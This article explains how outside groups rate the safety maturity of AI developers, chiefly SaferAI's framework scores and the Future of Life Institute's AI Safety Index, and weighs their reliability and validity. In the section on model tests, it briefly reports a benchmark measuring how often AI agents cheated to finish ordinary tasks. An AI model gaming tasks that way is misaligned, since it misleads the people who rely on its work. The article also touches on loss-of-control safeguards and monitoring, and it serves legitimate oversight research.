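# Rating the safety maturity of AI developers: what the ratings measure and whether they can be compared

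## What is a safety maturity rating, and who rates AI developers?

A safety maturity rating is a score, grade or level that an assessor gives an organisation for how it manages the risks of its work. Since 2023, several outside groups have published such ratings for the companies that build the most capable AI models, such as Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI. The best known is probably the *AI Safety Index* (2026) from the Future of Life Institute, a US think tank. The July 2026 edition gave nine companies grades between C+ and F.

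Safety maturity is the degree to which an organisation's practices for managing risk are developed, consistent and verified. It is distinct from how much harm the organisation's products have caused, which also depends on how many people use them. A careless developer with few customers may go for years without an accident, while a careful one with hundreds of millions of users will probably have some. Whether mature practices lead to less harm is an empirical question.

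### The staged models of software engineering

The idea of maturity as a series of stages owes most to software engineering. In the 1980s the US Department of Defense had trouble with contractors who delivered software late, or delivered software that did not work. It funded the Software Engineering Institute at Carnegie Mellon University to find a way of telling capable contractors from the rest, and in 1991 the institute published the Capability Maturity Model, which sorts organisations into five levels:

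1. Initial: people work ad hoc, and success depends on individual effort.
2. Repeatable: managers track cost, schedule and function well enough to repeat an earlier success on a similar project.
3. Defined: the whole organisation follows one documented process, which each project adapts.
4. Managed: staff measure the process and the product in detail and steer by the measurements.
5. Optimizing: the organisation uses those measurements to keep improving the process.

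An assessor who applies the model examines how people work and pays little attention to the programs they write. The rationale is that a good process should keep producing good programs, whereas a single good program may be a fluke. Researchers have studied separately whether this holds. An organisation reaches a level only when it has every practice the model requires for that level and all lower ones, so a firm with excellent measurements but no control over its schedules stays at the lowest level.

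Raters of AI developers have mostly dropped the cumulative rule. They add up or average scores over many items, so strength in one area can make up for weakness in another, and two companies with the same score can be quite different. SaferAI, a French non-profit, started with something closer to the older maturity levels. Its post *Towards quantitative AI risk management* describes a grade out of five, where a score above four means "strong AI risk management", and every company scored well below that. By July 2025, according to Semafor's *AI risk management practices are severely lacking* (2025), SaferAI had moved to percentages, where 0% means that a company's document does not mention a principle at all.

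### Tests, ratings, audits and assurance levels

"Safety assessment" can mean several different things. One is a model test, which measures how a single AI system behaves on set tasks. The *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, from the AI security company Gray Swan, is a collection of such tests. By December 2026, it had 17 benchmarks and reports on 78 models. One benchmark gives the share of runs in which an AI agent (a model that carries out tasks by itself) cheated to complete ordinary work, averaged over 25 scenarios. Each result applies only to the model tested, so the next release needs a new test.

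A maturity rating assesses an organisation. eWeek's *No Major AI Lab Tops C+ in 2026 AI Safety Index* notes that the Index's scores do not certify how safely any individual model performs.

*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) defines an audit as a systematic examination of an organisation's activities, records, technologies and claims by a qualified party, who then vouches that stated information is accurate or that the organisation meets a standard. For an audit of a leading AI developer, the paper also requires deep access to non-public information. It uses "assessment" as the broader term, covering both verification (confirming that a specific claim, such as a figure for computing power, is true) and evaluation (measuring or analysing a system or the organisation that runs it). An engagement is one agreed piece of assessment by an outside assessor, for or at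 a developer, with a set scope, period and access.

An assurance level is how much confidence an assessment's conclusion deserves, whether the conclusion is good or bad. Brundage and colleagues propose four levels. At the lower levels, the assessor relies more on what the company supplies.

A hypothetical developer, Larkfield, shows how much the four can differ. Its only model does very well on the test because it resists nearly every attempt to extract help with chemical weapons. But a rater gives Larkfield an F because it has no published safety policy, nobody in charge of risk and no channel for employees to raise concerns. Larkfield then pays an auditor to check its computer security against a standard of forty controls, and it passes all forty. The assurance level is low, though, because the auditor spent only three days on documents Larkfield had picked out and never looked at the systems.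 If the auditor had spent three months examining the systems and found half the controls missing, the result would be bad but the assurance level would be high.

### Promises, practice and outcomes

A rater can judge a developer by its public promises, its staff's observable actions, or the results of those promises and actions.

The promises are the easiest to find, because many developers now publish a safety framework, which is a policy on how the company identifies, measures and limits severe risks from its most capable models. The names vary (Anthropic has a Responsible Scaling Policy, OpenAI a Preparedness Framework). The research organisation METR introduced the concept in 2023, and its *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) traces how the frameworks spread. The first company piloted one in September 2023. In May 2024, at an international summit in Seoul, sixteen companies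 agreed to produce them under the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, and four more joined later. By December 2025, twelve frameworks were public.

A typical framework identifies a dangerous capability, such as giving a novice real help with a biological weapon, and sets a threshold for it. The company commits to testing its models against the threshold and lists the security measures and safeguards it will apply once a model approaches it. By METR's count, all twelve frameworks describe deployment safeguards and some form of accountability, nine give conditions for halting deployment, and eight give conditions for halting development.

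METR's count records only whether an element is present, whereas a rater has to judge how much of it is there, which can give quite different results. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025), the paper behind SaferAI's percentages, also examines twelve frameworks. The median score for risk governance, which covers decision-making, oversight and audit, was 20%, and seven of the twelve companies scored zero on internal audit.

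A company's practice is harder to observe. A rater may send the company a questionnaire, read its test reports or use what former employees have said. An assessor with access may interview staff and inspect records. Outcomes include incidents, misuse and, in a looser sense, how released models behave in tests.

These kinds of evidence can conflict. A company may have a good policy and undercut it. The Future of Life Institute found the quality of Meta's whistleblowing policy reasonable but faulted the company for enforcing a non-disparagement agreement. A company may also do more than it publishes. Brundage and colleagues note that developers already withhold details of how someone might misuse a model to build a weapon, since those details could help an attacker. And a company can rewrite a promise without immediately changing how its engineers work. According to the Institute, Anthropic,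 OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta have all weakened or voided earlier pledges to pause unilaterally. A rater who relies on documents would record such a change at once, though it might not affect anyone's work until much later, if at all.

A California law, SB 53, may widen the gap. Stelling and colleagues point out that it requires large developers to publish a framework and allows fines of up to $1 million for each violation of the company's own framework. It is unclear what would count as a violation, but a vague framework contains fewer commitments that a company could break, which gives cautious lawyers a reason to prefer "may consider" to "will".

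Outcomes differ from both promises and practice because they depend on luck, how many people use the product, and whether anyone notices when something goes wrong.

### The main raters and their readers

An early attempt at scoring came just before the UK's AI Safety Summit of 2023. On 27 October, the British government published 42 best practices for AI developers, and six companies released their safety policies. *Rapid review finds leading AI companies are not meeting UK Government best practice*, by Ó hÉigeartaigh, Lannquist and 13 colleagues, then compared the two. It gave a company two points for each practice it met, one for each it "maybe" met and none for each it failed. Anthropic scored highest, at 82%, and Meta lowest, at 48%. The article describes the top figure as the share of practices met, which is a little generous. The percentages are shares of the 84 available points, so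 a company with "maybe" for every practice would have scored 50% without clearly meeting any.

Zach Stein-Perlman, who co-wrote the article, went on to run AI Lab Watch, a website that scores developers on a wide range of safety practices. The Foundation Model Transparency Index, led by researchers at Stanford University, is narrower. It scores companies on how much they disclose about their data, computing power, models and users, so a company could score well while being open about poor practices. The index is included here because most other raters can only work with what companies disclose.

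Private assessors, such as METR and Apollo Research, work with individual developers and usually publish findings instead of a grade. Brundage and colleagues surveyed this work as of December 2025 and found that most evaluators had no more access to a model than an ordinary customer has, and that their contract terms were rarely public. They write that auditing as their paper defines it "does not yet exist", but they also count METR's review of an Anthropic risk report among the first audits at their lowest level, so the practice seems to have barely started.

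| Rater | Evidence used | Scale | Companies covered | Latest edition |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Future of Life Institute, AI Safety Index | Public documents, benchmark results, company survey | A to F, from a panel of seven experts | 9 | July 2026 |
| SaferAI, method in Stelling and colleagues | Published safety frameworks | 0–100%, from 65 weighted criteria | 12 | 2025 paper; ratings reportedly updated July 2026 |
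| AI Lab Watch | Mainly public information | Percentage | A handful of leading developers | Running website, no numbered editions |
| Foundation Model Transparency Index | Company disclosures | 0–100, one point per indicator | 13 | Third edition, December 2025 |
| Private assessors | Access to models; sometimes internal documents and staff | Usually none; written findings | A few developers, by agreement | One engagement at a time |

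SaferAI calls the individual items on which it scores developers "criteria", while the AI Safety Index calls them "indicators". On 2 December 2026, the Future of Life Institute's home page still listed the summer edition of the index among its recent projects.

The people who might use these results want different things from them. A business or government agency that buys AI services usually lacks the expertise to examine a developer and would rather rely on a shared outside judgement. Insurers need some measure of risk before they can set a price. Brundage and colleagues report that some insurers now exclude harms from AI altogether, and they cite a proposed underwriting standard under which audit status would count. Investors want to know their exposure. Regulators in the European Union and California have written frameworks into their rules, so officials have a reason to care how complete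 those documents are. Employees and job applicants matter too. Stelling and colleagues cite research suggesting that companies respond to public evaluation particularly where their reputation affects hiring or their dealings with regulators.

Much of this is a forecast of what ratings and audits could do, and the forecasters have a stake in it. Staff of METR, Apollo Research, SaferAI and the AI Underwriting Company, the firm behind the proposed insurance standard, co-wrote *Frontier AI Auditing*. The forecast may still be right, but their stake is a reason to want evidence that a rating has led an insurer to change a premium or a buyer to change suppliers.

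### Reliability and validity

A rating is reliable to the extent that different assessors, or the same assessor at different times, give the same evidence the same score. In the British exercise, at least two people independently assigned and checked each score. If one scorer had marked ten practices "maybe" and another had marked the same ten "meets", their totals would have differed by ten points out of 84, or about 12 percentage points, which is more than a full letter grade on the group's scale. The Future of Life Institute keeps its panellists' individual grades confidential, so outsiders cannot see how much the seven experts disagreed.

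Construct validity is the degree to which a score measures the thing it is named after. The page count of a safety framework would be a reliable rating, because everyone who counted would get the same number, but it would be a poor measure of safety maturity. In a less obvious, real case, all six companies in the British exercise met the practice "Conduct research to advance AI safety", and Ó hÉigeartaigh and colleagues suspected that the wording was too broad to distinguish between them.

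A low score on the Future of Life Institute's AI Safety Index may partly reflect something other than poor safety. Mistral, a French developer that came last in July 2026, told AFP that the Index's framework does not suit its practice of releasing models that anyone can download and modify. The same AFP report, published by NDTV as *Global AI Firms Lag On Safety Measures, Report Warns*, names four companies that did not answer the Institute's survey: Mistral, Alibaba, xAI and DeepSeek. They also have the four lowest scores. Companies that neglect safety may also ignore questionnaires, or the score may partly measure willingness to reply, and it is hard to tell which from outside. However, Z.ai, a Chinese developer that is not among the four, scored 0.88 out of 4, and Alibaba scored 0.87, so answering the survey cannot have raised the score much in every case.

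Predictive validity is the degree to which a score forecasts a later outcome, in this case incidents. Checking it requires a dated rating, a record of later incidents and a measure of exposure, such as the hours a developer's agents ran. Suppose developer A scores 30% and has twelve incidents in the following year over four million agent hours, while developer B scores 15% and has six over one million. The higher-rated developer did better, because A's incident rate (incidents divided by exposure) is three per million hours and B's is six. The incident counts alone would suggest the opposite. Two companies are too few to show whether a rating predicts incidents, and few developers publish the hours.

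## How does SaferAI score a developer's published safety framework?

SaferAI scores a developer's published safety framework against a fixed list of criteria. Anyone can read these frameworks, whereas few developers publish the figures needed to calculate an incident rate. SaferAI also publishes the passages and reasoning behind each score, so readers can see exactly where they disagree with it.

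### How the scorers work

Stelling and colleagues scored the twelve companies that had kept a promise, made in connection with the Seoul summit of 2024, to publish a framework. They range from Anthropic and OpenAI to Naver, a South Korean internet company, and G42, a technology group from the United Arab Emirates. METR listed the same twelve in December 2025. Six companies that broke the promise, including Mistral, got no score, and neither did Alibaba or DeepSeek, which never made it. Cohere, a Canadian developer, came last with 8%, but only among companies that had published a framework.

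The scorers read only the frameworks. SaferAI's first ratings, in 2024, had also included research papers and model cards (the reports that developers release with a new model). The scorers left these out mainly because a framework is a standing commitment, while a model card may describe something the company did once. Large companies also publish more, so including these documents could have raised their scores.

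SaferAI derived its 65 criteria from an earlier paper of its own, which adapts risk management from industries such as nuclear power and aviation. The criteria fall into four dimensions:

- Risk identification (9 criteria): how the company classifies known risks, looks for unknown ones and works out how each could lead to harm.
- Risk analysis and evaluation (15 criteria): how much risk the company accepts, and which measurements would show that a model had become too dangerous or a safeguard too weak.
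- Risk treatment (21 criteria): computer security, safeguards against misuse and against loss of control (a model acting against its developer's wishes), and checks that all of these still work.
- Risk governance (20 criteria): who decides, who can object, who audits, and what the company tells outsiders.

Scorers use a checklist and a seven-step scale for each criterion. A framework gets 0% for a criterion it doesn't mention, 10% for a bare acknowledgement, 25% for a partial treatment with few details, and 50% for a decent treatment with important gaps. It gets 75% for substantial detail with minor gaps, 90% for comprehensive detail, and 100% for an exemplary treatment. The steps are smaller at the ends, mainly because the scorers wanted to separate companies that never mention a subject from those that mention it in passing.

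One researcher did the initial scoring for three of the dimensions, and a second did it for governance. Two others then reviewed all 780 scores (65 criteria for each of 12 companies), and the group discussed its disagreements until few remained. This process probably makes the scores more consistent across companies, but it doesn't test their reliability. That would require two people to score the same frameworks independently.

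### An example: stating a risk tolerance

A risk tolerance is the maximum risk a company is willing to accept. Its most exact form combines a severity with a probability over some period, such as a chance below 1% per year of more than $500 million in economic damage. SaferAI has one criterion for a tolerance stated in words, one for a tolerance that includes probabilities, and one for a tolerance with numbers for both severity and probability.

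xAI's August 2025 framework sets its limit for misuse at a hundred deaths or $1 billion of damage from weapons of mass destruction or cyberterrorism against critical infrastructure. It sets no limit for loss of control, and SaferAI gave it 50% on the criterion for stating a risk tolerance in words. The framework doesn't state how likely such a disaster would have to be before the risk became unacceptable, so it got zero on both criteria that involve probability. The three scores count equally and average 17%.

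Two further criteria are whether the company sought guidance from regulators or the public when setting its risk tolerance, and whether it justified any departure from the risk levels that other industries accept. xAI scored zero on both. They carry a fifth of the weight for this topic, so xAI's overall score for setting a risk tolerance is 13%.

Meta scored highest on the topic, with 22%, because it describes the catastrophic outcomes it wants to prevent for each type of risk. Google DeepMind scored 4%. It ties its thresholds to a "heightened risk of severe harm" but doesn't define the phrase.

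Some of these scores are debatable. OpenAI counts harm as severe if it kills or gravely injures thousands of people or causes hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage. Neither OpenAI nor xAI gives a probability, yet OpenAI got 10% on the criterion for including probabilities and xAI got zero. The difference is hard to explain from the two passages, though it adds only about 0.2 points to OpenAI's total.

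### From 65 scores to one percentage

The scorers take a weighted average of the criteria within each topic, and then of the topics within each dimension. Each dimension counts for a quarter of the total. Anthropic scored 26% for risk identification, 21% for analysis, 41% for treatment and 49% for governance, so its overall score is

(26 + 21 + 41 + 49) / 4 = 34.25, or 34%.

The weights within a dimension are SaferAI's own estimates of importance, and multiplying them through produces large differences in how much each criterion counts. Covering the main known risks counts for 5% of the total, while a commitment to let outside evaluators write their reports without interference counts for just under 0.2%. All twelve companies scored zero on that commitment, and full marks would add about a fifth of a point to a company's total.

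Small scoring disagreements can also change the order of companies with similar totals. If a scorer moved one company from 50% to 75% on covering known risks, its total would rise by 1.25 points, more than the gap between Anthropic at 34% and OpenAI at 33%. I think a few disputed scores like this are unavoidable, but they could not explain the gap between 34% and 8%.

SaferAI scores a company's security measures and its safeguards against misuse in two ways, and the higher score counts. One score is for how well the company describes and justifies the measures, and the other is for the strength of its process for outside verification. No company scored above 25% for outside verification, and none gained from this option because none scored higher on it than on its own descriptions.

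### Results and the peer ceiling

| Company | Governance | Treatment | Identification | Analysis | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 49% | 41% | 26% | 21% | 34% |
| OpenAI | 35% | 38% | 32% | 28% | 33% |
| G42 | 38% | 24% | 17% | 18% | 24% |
| Meta | 15% | 20% | 23% | 27% | 21% |
| Google DeepMind | 12% | 27% | 22% | 21% | 20% |
| Microsoft | 25% | 28% | 7% | 13% | 18% |
| Amazon | 21% | 23% | 11% | 16% | 18% |
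| xAI | 16% | 5% | 22% | 21% | 16% |
| NVIDIA | 23% | 14% | 14% | 11% | 16% |
| Magic | 10% | 8% | 12% | 14% | 11% |
| Naver | 18% | 8% | 7% | 7% | 10% |
| Cohere | 7% | 12% | 7% | 5% | 8% |
| Median | 20% | 21% | 16% | 17% | 18% |
| Peer ceiling | 75% | 54% | 47% | 39% | 54% |

No company reached 50% in any dimension. Only one of the 780 scores is 100%, which Anthropic received for committing to repeat its capability evaluations both at fixed intervals and whenever computing power grows by a set amount.

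The peer ceiling is the score a developer would get by matching the highest score any rated company got on each criterion. For example, OpenAI and Naver each got 90% for a board committee that oversees risk decisions, and Anthropic got 75% for its Long-Term Benefit Trust, an oversight body outside the board. No company scored well on both criteria, so none got more than 50% for oversight overall, but the ceiling is 83%.

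A company that matched the best score on each of the 65 criteria would get 54%, three times the median. One that matched the best overall result in each dimension would get about 38%. The other 16 points or so come from good provisions in frameworks that are weaker elsewhere. On 16 of the 65 criteria, the top score belongs to a company outside the five leading developers. Stelling and colleagues suggest that the leaders could learn from these companies, or that companies with less advanced models find it easier to publish ambitious promises because they face less pressure to carry them out.

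The gap between median and ceiling is 55 percentage points for governance, 33 for treatment, 31 for identification and 22 for analysis. Stelling and colleagues think governance has the largest gap because companies could copy risk committees and audit functions from banking or aviation but mostly haven't. For risk analysis, the methods may not exist yet. This is plausible, but the ceiling is slightly inflated. It takes the highest of twelve scores on each criterion, so one overly generous score can raise it, while an overly harsh one usually has no effect. It also assumes that provisions from different companies would work together. The ceiling is therefore good evidence that a company could write a stronger framework, but weaker evidence that it could carry one out.

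On some items, nearly every company scored close to zero. For example, nine companies got nothing for a process to find previously unknown types of risk, and the other three got at most 10%. OpenAI's earlier framework included a dedicated workstream for this. Anthropic got no credit for the research on open-ended adversarial testing it published in 2022, because the scorers couldn't tell from its current framework whether the practice had continued.

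The median score for safeguards against loss of control was 6%. No company scored above 10% for setting a measurable target for its safeguards against misuse, such as a maximum rate at which attackers get past them. Eight companies scored zero on whether they have an executive risk officer, and nine scored zero on whether they have a management committee dedicated to risk.

### Firm and hedged promises

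A company generally scores lower for writing "we may consider" than for writing "we will". One purpose of a framework is to set the company's response before a danger appears, so that outsiders can examine the plan and later check whether the company followed it, and "we may consider" gives them no commitment to check.

xAI lost marks this way. In the version of February 2025, it committed to having outsiders test its safeguards and to notifying law enforcement immediately in some cases. In August it dropped the commitment to outside tests and wrote that it "may notify" the authorities. The scorers lowered its marks for outside verification, audit, incident response and information sharing.

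But hedged wording may be honest. Google DeepMind states that it attaches no explicit level of acceptable risk to its thresholds for misalignment (a model pursuing aims its developers didn't intend) because those thresholds are exploratory, which seems like a fair description of the science. SaferAI still marked the company down for this, giving it 10% on the criterion for stating a risk tolerance in words. A rival could presumably have scored higher by making up a number.

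Firm thresholds can also distort what a company reports. *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, by the AI governance research organisation GovAI, says Anthropic rewrote its policy partly because the old one gave it an incentive not to declare that a model had reached a higher threshold, since doing so would have triggered very costly measures or even a pause. A framework with such thresholds could score well with SaferAI while making the company's own risk assessments less trustworthy.

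I think this objection only partly succeeds, because a company can be unsure of its methods and still commit to a firm response. For example, it could write that it doesn't know whether its safeguards will hold, but that it won't release the model until an outside team has tried and failed to break them. Companies can also earn some credit for candour under the criteria. Google DeepMind got 50%, the highest score, for acknowledging that its safeguards against loss of control depend on assumptions about the model. On some criteria, a company can make up for hedged wording with outside audits.

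The scorers don't apply the penalty mechanically either. OpenAI and xAI both got 50% on the criterion for halting development. OpenAI commits to "halt further development" at its critical thresholds, while xAI says it "may temporarily fully shut down the relevant system" if the risks are "material and unjustifiable". Stelling and colleagues themselves call xAI's wording heavily hedged. Each framework has other strengths and gaps on this criterion, but xAI seems to have lost less for its "may" than the general rule would suggest.

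The scorers are also wary of promises that depend on rivals. In the version of its framework they assessed, Anthropic reserved the right to lower its safeguards if a competitor had already developed the same dangerous capabilities without equivalent protection. GovAI's *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors* lists six companies whose frameworks allow such comparisons: Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and Amazon. If one of them lowers its standards, the others can cite it as the new baseline. Stelling and colleagues also report an opposing view from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry association, that fixed thresholds could put careful companies at a disadvantage.

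Whether SaferAI is right to prefer firm wording depends on what a framework is for. Stelling and colleagues distinguish between a document that helps a company develop its own risk management and one that outsiders can use to hold the company to account. Hedging is reasonable in an internal working document, but SaferAI's preference seems right to me for the second kind, even if it makes companies somewhat less candid.

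### Written commitments and actual practice

Stelling and colleagues accept that their scores can be too low or too high, because a company's practices can be better or worse than those described in its documents. A careful company with a short framework may score below a careless one with a detailed framework.

SaferAI replies that its criteria cover practices a company should document publicly. Detailed promises may expose the company to legal liability, but SaferAI regards this as part of the accountability a framework should provide. In its view, a low score means that the framework, taken at face value, probably describes inadequate risk management. This is a good defence of the score as a rating of documents, but it doesn't establish that a low-scoring company manages its risks badly, as many readers will infer from a headline percentage.

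At least one company has clearly done less than it promised. xAI committed in its framework to share evaluation results, but it released Grok 4 in July 2025 without a model card. The draft framework also contained specific capability thresholds, which Grok 4 exceeded on tests of cyber capability. xAI left those thresholds out of the final version in August.

The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) warns more broadly that stated commitments at Google DeepMind, OpenAI and xAI are "an unreliable proxy for actual safety practice", because the leadership's reassuring public messages don't match the companies' commercial conduct and positions on legislation. This finding is mostly about what executives say in public, so it doesn't show how often companies break specific clauses of their frameworks. Stelling and colleagues can't check this either, but they point to independent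 audits and fines under California's SB 53 as possible remedies.

The scorers assess whether a process is present, so a company can score well and do everything it promises, but do it badly. For example, it might define capability thresholds that are too high to catch a dangerous model before release, or promise an outside audit and choose an auditor with little expertise or independence. Stelling and colleagues concede that their method can't detect such problems. Detecting them would take internal documents and data on whether safeguards work. The scale's wording is also a problem, because a score of 90% requires that implementation "appears complete, robust, and mature", and nobody can observe implementation in a policy document.

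The last limit SaferAI discusses is that scoring requires judgement, so reasonable people may disagree about whether a passage is a partial treatment (25%) or a moderate one (50%). To address this, SaferAI cites the review by additional researchers, the rescoring of frameworks that changed during the study, and the publication of more than 100,000 words of reasoning and suggestions. I find the publication most convincing, because a critic can replace any score they dispute and recalculate the total.

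### SaferAI's part in writing G42's framework

SaferAI helped write G42's framework and then rated it. G42 came third, ahead of Meta and Google DeepMind. Stelling and colleagues disclose the connection in footnotes but describe no separate scoring procedure for G42.

SaferAI's raters may have been lenient with G42's framework because their own organisation had worked on it. Even if the scoring was fair, SaferAI's advice is likely to produce the kind of passage its checklists call for, so part of G42's score may reflect familiarity with the criteria. G42 scored 90% for annual external audits, for describing the level of security required at each capability threshold, and for its management risk committee, which no other company has in comparable form. But it scored zero for assigning an owner to each risk and for board oversight, which would be odd omissions in a document written mainly to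 score well.

Excluding G42 would have little effect on the overall findings. The median would still be 18%, and the peer ceiling would fall from 54% to about 52%. The governance ceiling would fall from 75% to about 70%, mostly because of the risk committee. G42's own position is the result that most needs checking, and an outside group could check it by rescoring G42's framework against the published criteria.

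### Changes since the scoring

Several companies have revised their frameworks since SaferAI scored them. SaferAI scored version 2.2 of Anthropic's policy, from May 2025. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026) took effect on 24 February, and *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) followed on 8 July. The Future of Life Institute lists OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI among the companies that have published and updated fuller frameworks.

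In version 3.0 of its Responsible Scaling Policy, Anthropic removed its commitment to pause unilaterally. According to GovAI, Anthropic's main argument is that the level of catastrophic risk depends on all the leading developers, and that if Anthropic slowed down alone, less responsible companies could take the lead. In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, the blogger thezvi objects that nothing in the new version is a commitment. The policy now separates what Anthropic will do by itself from what it thinks the whole industry should have to do. He argues that if safety requires the industry-wide measures, then anything less from Anthropic is insufficient by its own account.

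It isn't clear how the rewrite would change Anthropic's score. The criterion for halting development counts for 3.25% of the total, and Anthropic had 50% on it, so falling to zero would lower its total by only 1.6 points. The new policy also has sections on risk reports and external review, including how Anthropic selects the reviewers and what access they get. Under the old policy, Anthropic had only 10% for letting outsiders vet its evaluation methods, so it might gain points there, and its total could conceivably have risen even though it gave up the promise to pause.

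The paper's scores predate SaferAI's reported July 2026 update, so they are ratings of the 2025 frameworks and should not be taken as SaferAI's current view of the companies.

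## How does the AI Safety Index grade a company?

For the AI Safety Index, staff at the Future of Life Institute collect evidence on each company, and a panel of outside experts uses its judgement to assign letter grades, without the fixed weights that SaferAI uses. The latest edition, Summer 2026, is the fourth. It covers nine companies, including Mistral, Alibaba Cloud and DeepSeek, which SaferAI did not score.

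### The evidence

The Institute uses 37 indicators in six domains:

- Risk assessment (6 indicators): tests for dangerous capabilities, outside testing before release, and rewards for people who find flaws.
- Current harms (9): results on safety benchmarks, watermarking, user privacy, military work and major incidents.
- Safety frameworks (4): the same four dimensions that SaferAI scores.
- Existential safety (4): how the company plans to control AI that matches or exceeds human abilities, how it monitors models it uses internally, and what safety research it does or supports.
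- Governance and accountability (4): the company's legal structure, plus three indicators on whistleblowing.
- Information sharing (10): what the company discloses about its models and incidents, which voluntary commitments it has joined, what its leaders say about extreme risks, and which laws it supports or opposes.

Staff stopped collecting evidence on 3 June 2026. Most of it came from public material such as model cards, research papers and press reports. To fill the gaps, they emailed each company a survey of 35 questions, nearly half of them about whistleblowing. Five of the nine companies answered, but xAI, which had answered before, did not.

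A company's survey answers can help or hurt its grade. Meta and Google DeepMind don't publish a whistleblowing policy, but reviewers could consider details the companies supplied in the survey or published elsewhere. OpenAI answered that it has no written requirement to notify any outside body of a serious incident, and that answer became its entry on notifying governments.

The evidence fills about 85 pages of grading sheets. For each indicator, the reviewers get a definition, an explanation of why it matters, some relevant laws, and the facts about each company. Under tests for biological and chemical weapons risks, for example, Anthropic's entry describes how nine biology experts and two chemistry experts probed Claude Opus 4.7, what they found, and why Anthropic concluded that the model needed strong safeguards. xAI's entry lists several knowledge tests but records that the company did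 not assign its model a risk level. For DeepSeek, Alibaba and Mistral, the entry is just "Not Mentioned".

### From seven reviewers to one score

The seven volunteer reviewers include the computer scientists Stuart Russell, of the University of California, Berkeley, and David Krueger, of the University of Montreal; Robert Trager, who studies AI governance at Oxford; and Sneha Revanur, who founded Encode, a group that advocates AI regulation. Each reviewer grades only the domains that match their expertise. They give every company one letter per domain and decide for themselves how much each indicator matters. The standards are absolute, so in principle all nine companies could get an A, or all nine could fail.

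The Institute converts the letters to numbers (an A is 4.0, an A- is 3.7, a B+ is 3.3, and so on down to 0 for an F) and averages the reviewers' grades within each domain. It then averages the six domain scores with equal weight.

| Company | Risk assessment | Current harms | Safety frameworks | Existential safety | Governance | Information sharing | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C+ | B- | B- | D+ | B | B+ | C+ (2.66) |
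| OpenAI | C+ | C | C+ | D+ | C | B- | C (2.28) |
| Google DeepMind | C+ | C | C | D | C- | B- | C (2.01) |
| Meta | D+ | D- | C- | F | D+ | D+ | D+ (1.32) |
| Z.ai | F | C- | D- | F | F | D | D- (0.88) |
| Alibaba Cloud | F | C- | D- | F | D- | D | D- (0.87) |
| xAI | D- | F | D | F | F | D | F (0.65) |
| DeepSeek | F | D- | F | F | F | D- | F (0.47) |
| Mistral | F | F | F | F | F | D- | F (0.33) |

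Every company received its lowest or joint lowest grade in existential safety. According to the Institute, reviewers found "no explicit safety strategy" even at the three leaders, which scored above the rest because they have done more research and given more support to outside researchers. An A would presumably require a convincing plan for controlling AI more capable than people, which the reviewers found nowhere in the industry. The low grades therefore partly reflect the state of the science, though it is fair to ask a company that is racing to build such systems for its plan.

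The three leaders also share some gaps in risk assessment. None had tested its current flagship model in a human uplift trial, which measures how much better people do at a harmful task with the model's help. Reviewers found almost no independent checking of the companies' own safety tests. OpenAI was the only company to disclose how its outside testing related to internal use of the model, and it acknowledged that this testing finished only after a period of broad internal use.

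### How firm are the letter grades?

OpenAI narrowly missed a C+. The published letters fit a rule in which a company gets a letter only when its score reaches that letter's value, so a C+ starts at 2.3 and OpenAI fell 0.02 short. The same rule fits all eight grades in the Institute's previous edition, where OpenAI's 2.31 earned a C+. In the current edition, the Institute gave OpenAI a "C+" in the text of its results and a "C" in the table, apparently by mistake.

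If all seven reviewers graded a domain, one of them could raise OpenAI's overall grade alone. Moving it up a full letter in that domain, from C to B for instance, would add 1/7 to the domain score and 1/42, or about 0.024, to the overall score:

2.28 + 0.024 = 2.304, which is a C+.

One reviewer may have even more influence, because not every reviewer graded every domain. With only three graders in a domain, the same change would add 1/18, or about 0.056, enough to lift Anthropic to a B- or xAI out of the failing grades.

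The Institute also rounds scores down to a letter grade. If it gave each company the nearest letter instead, six of the nine would get a higher grade. Anthropic would have a B-, and Mistral would be the only company with an F. The two results that made headlines, that no company did better than a C+ and that three failed, depend on rounding down.

The ranking of the companies is much more stable. With seven reviewers and six domains, there would be 42 grades per company. OpenAI would need grades a full letter higher on 16 of them to catch Anthropic, and Meta would need the same on 29 to catch Google DeepMind. But Z.ai and Alibaba are only 0.01 apart, so they are effectively tied. These sensitivity figures don't come from the Institute, but anyone can calculate them from its published scores and averaging method.

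### What the domains mix

The domains use very different kinds of evidence. Safety frameworks are promises, while the risk assessment domain covers only tests that companies have carried out. Four of the nine indicators for current harms are benchmarks, which measure how a model behaves. The information sharing domain includes public statements, positions on legislation and whether the company answered the Institute's survey. It also includes whether the company endorsed an October 2025 statement calling for a ban on developing superintelligence (AI far more capable than people) until there is strong public support and broad scientific consensus that it can be done safely.

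One argument for this breadth is that any single kind of evidence can mislead. Alibaba did better on benchmarks than reviewers expected, but it has no published safety framework. Reviewers thought several companies' whistleblowing policies were inconsistent with how those companies had treated employees. Political activity can matter too, since a company might follow its own safety policy carefully while helping to defeat a law that would bind less careful rivals. A broad rating also gives some information about companies that publish very little.

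The drawback is that it becomes hard to tell what the total measures, because part of it reflects national law. Under incident reporting, the Institute's sheets have identical entries for DeepSeek, Z.ai and Alibaba, which describe two Chinese regulations and nothing the companies themselves have done. There is a good reason to include the law, since Chinese companies may make fewer voluntary promises about issues that regulation already covers. But the Institute concedes that these companies' ratings largely reflect the Chinese regulatory environment, which is different from the maturity of a company's own practices.

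The lack of fixed weights makes the total even harder to interpret. If reviewers weighted every indicator in a domain equally, whistleblowing would make up 12.5% of the overall score, because three of the four governance indicators cover it, while a company's record on legislation would make up 1.7%. The real weights could be quite different and may vary between reviewers.

This freedom can also lead reviewers to treat companies unevenly. Military use is an indicator for all nine companies, but the Institute reports that reviewers explicitly weighed it only for Anthropic. xAI has committed to military deployment "without ideological constraints", and Mistral builds defence applications. The effect was probably small, since Anthropic still received the best grade for current harms.

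The reviewers also don't always follow the evidence as the sheets present it. They criticised OpenAI for opposing California's SB 53, but the sheet lists OpenAI's position on the bill as "No public stance". The same sheet also describes a letter in which OpenAI urged California to align with federal and global rules instead of adding its own. One reviewer could reasonably read that letter as opposition, while another could follow the listed position and give a higher grade.

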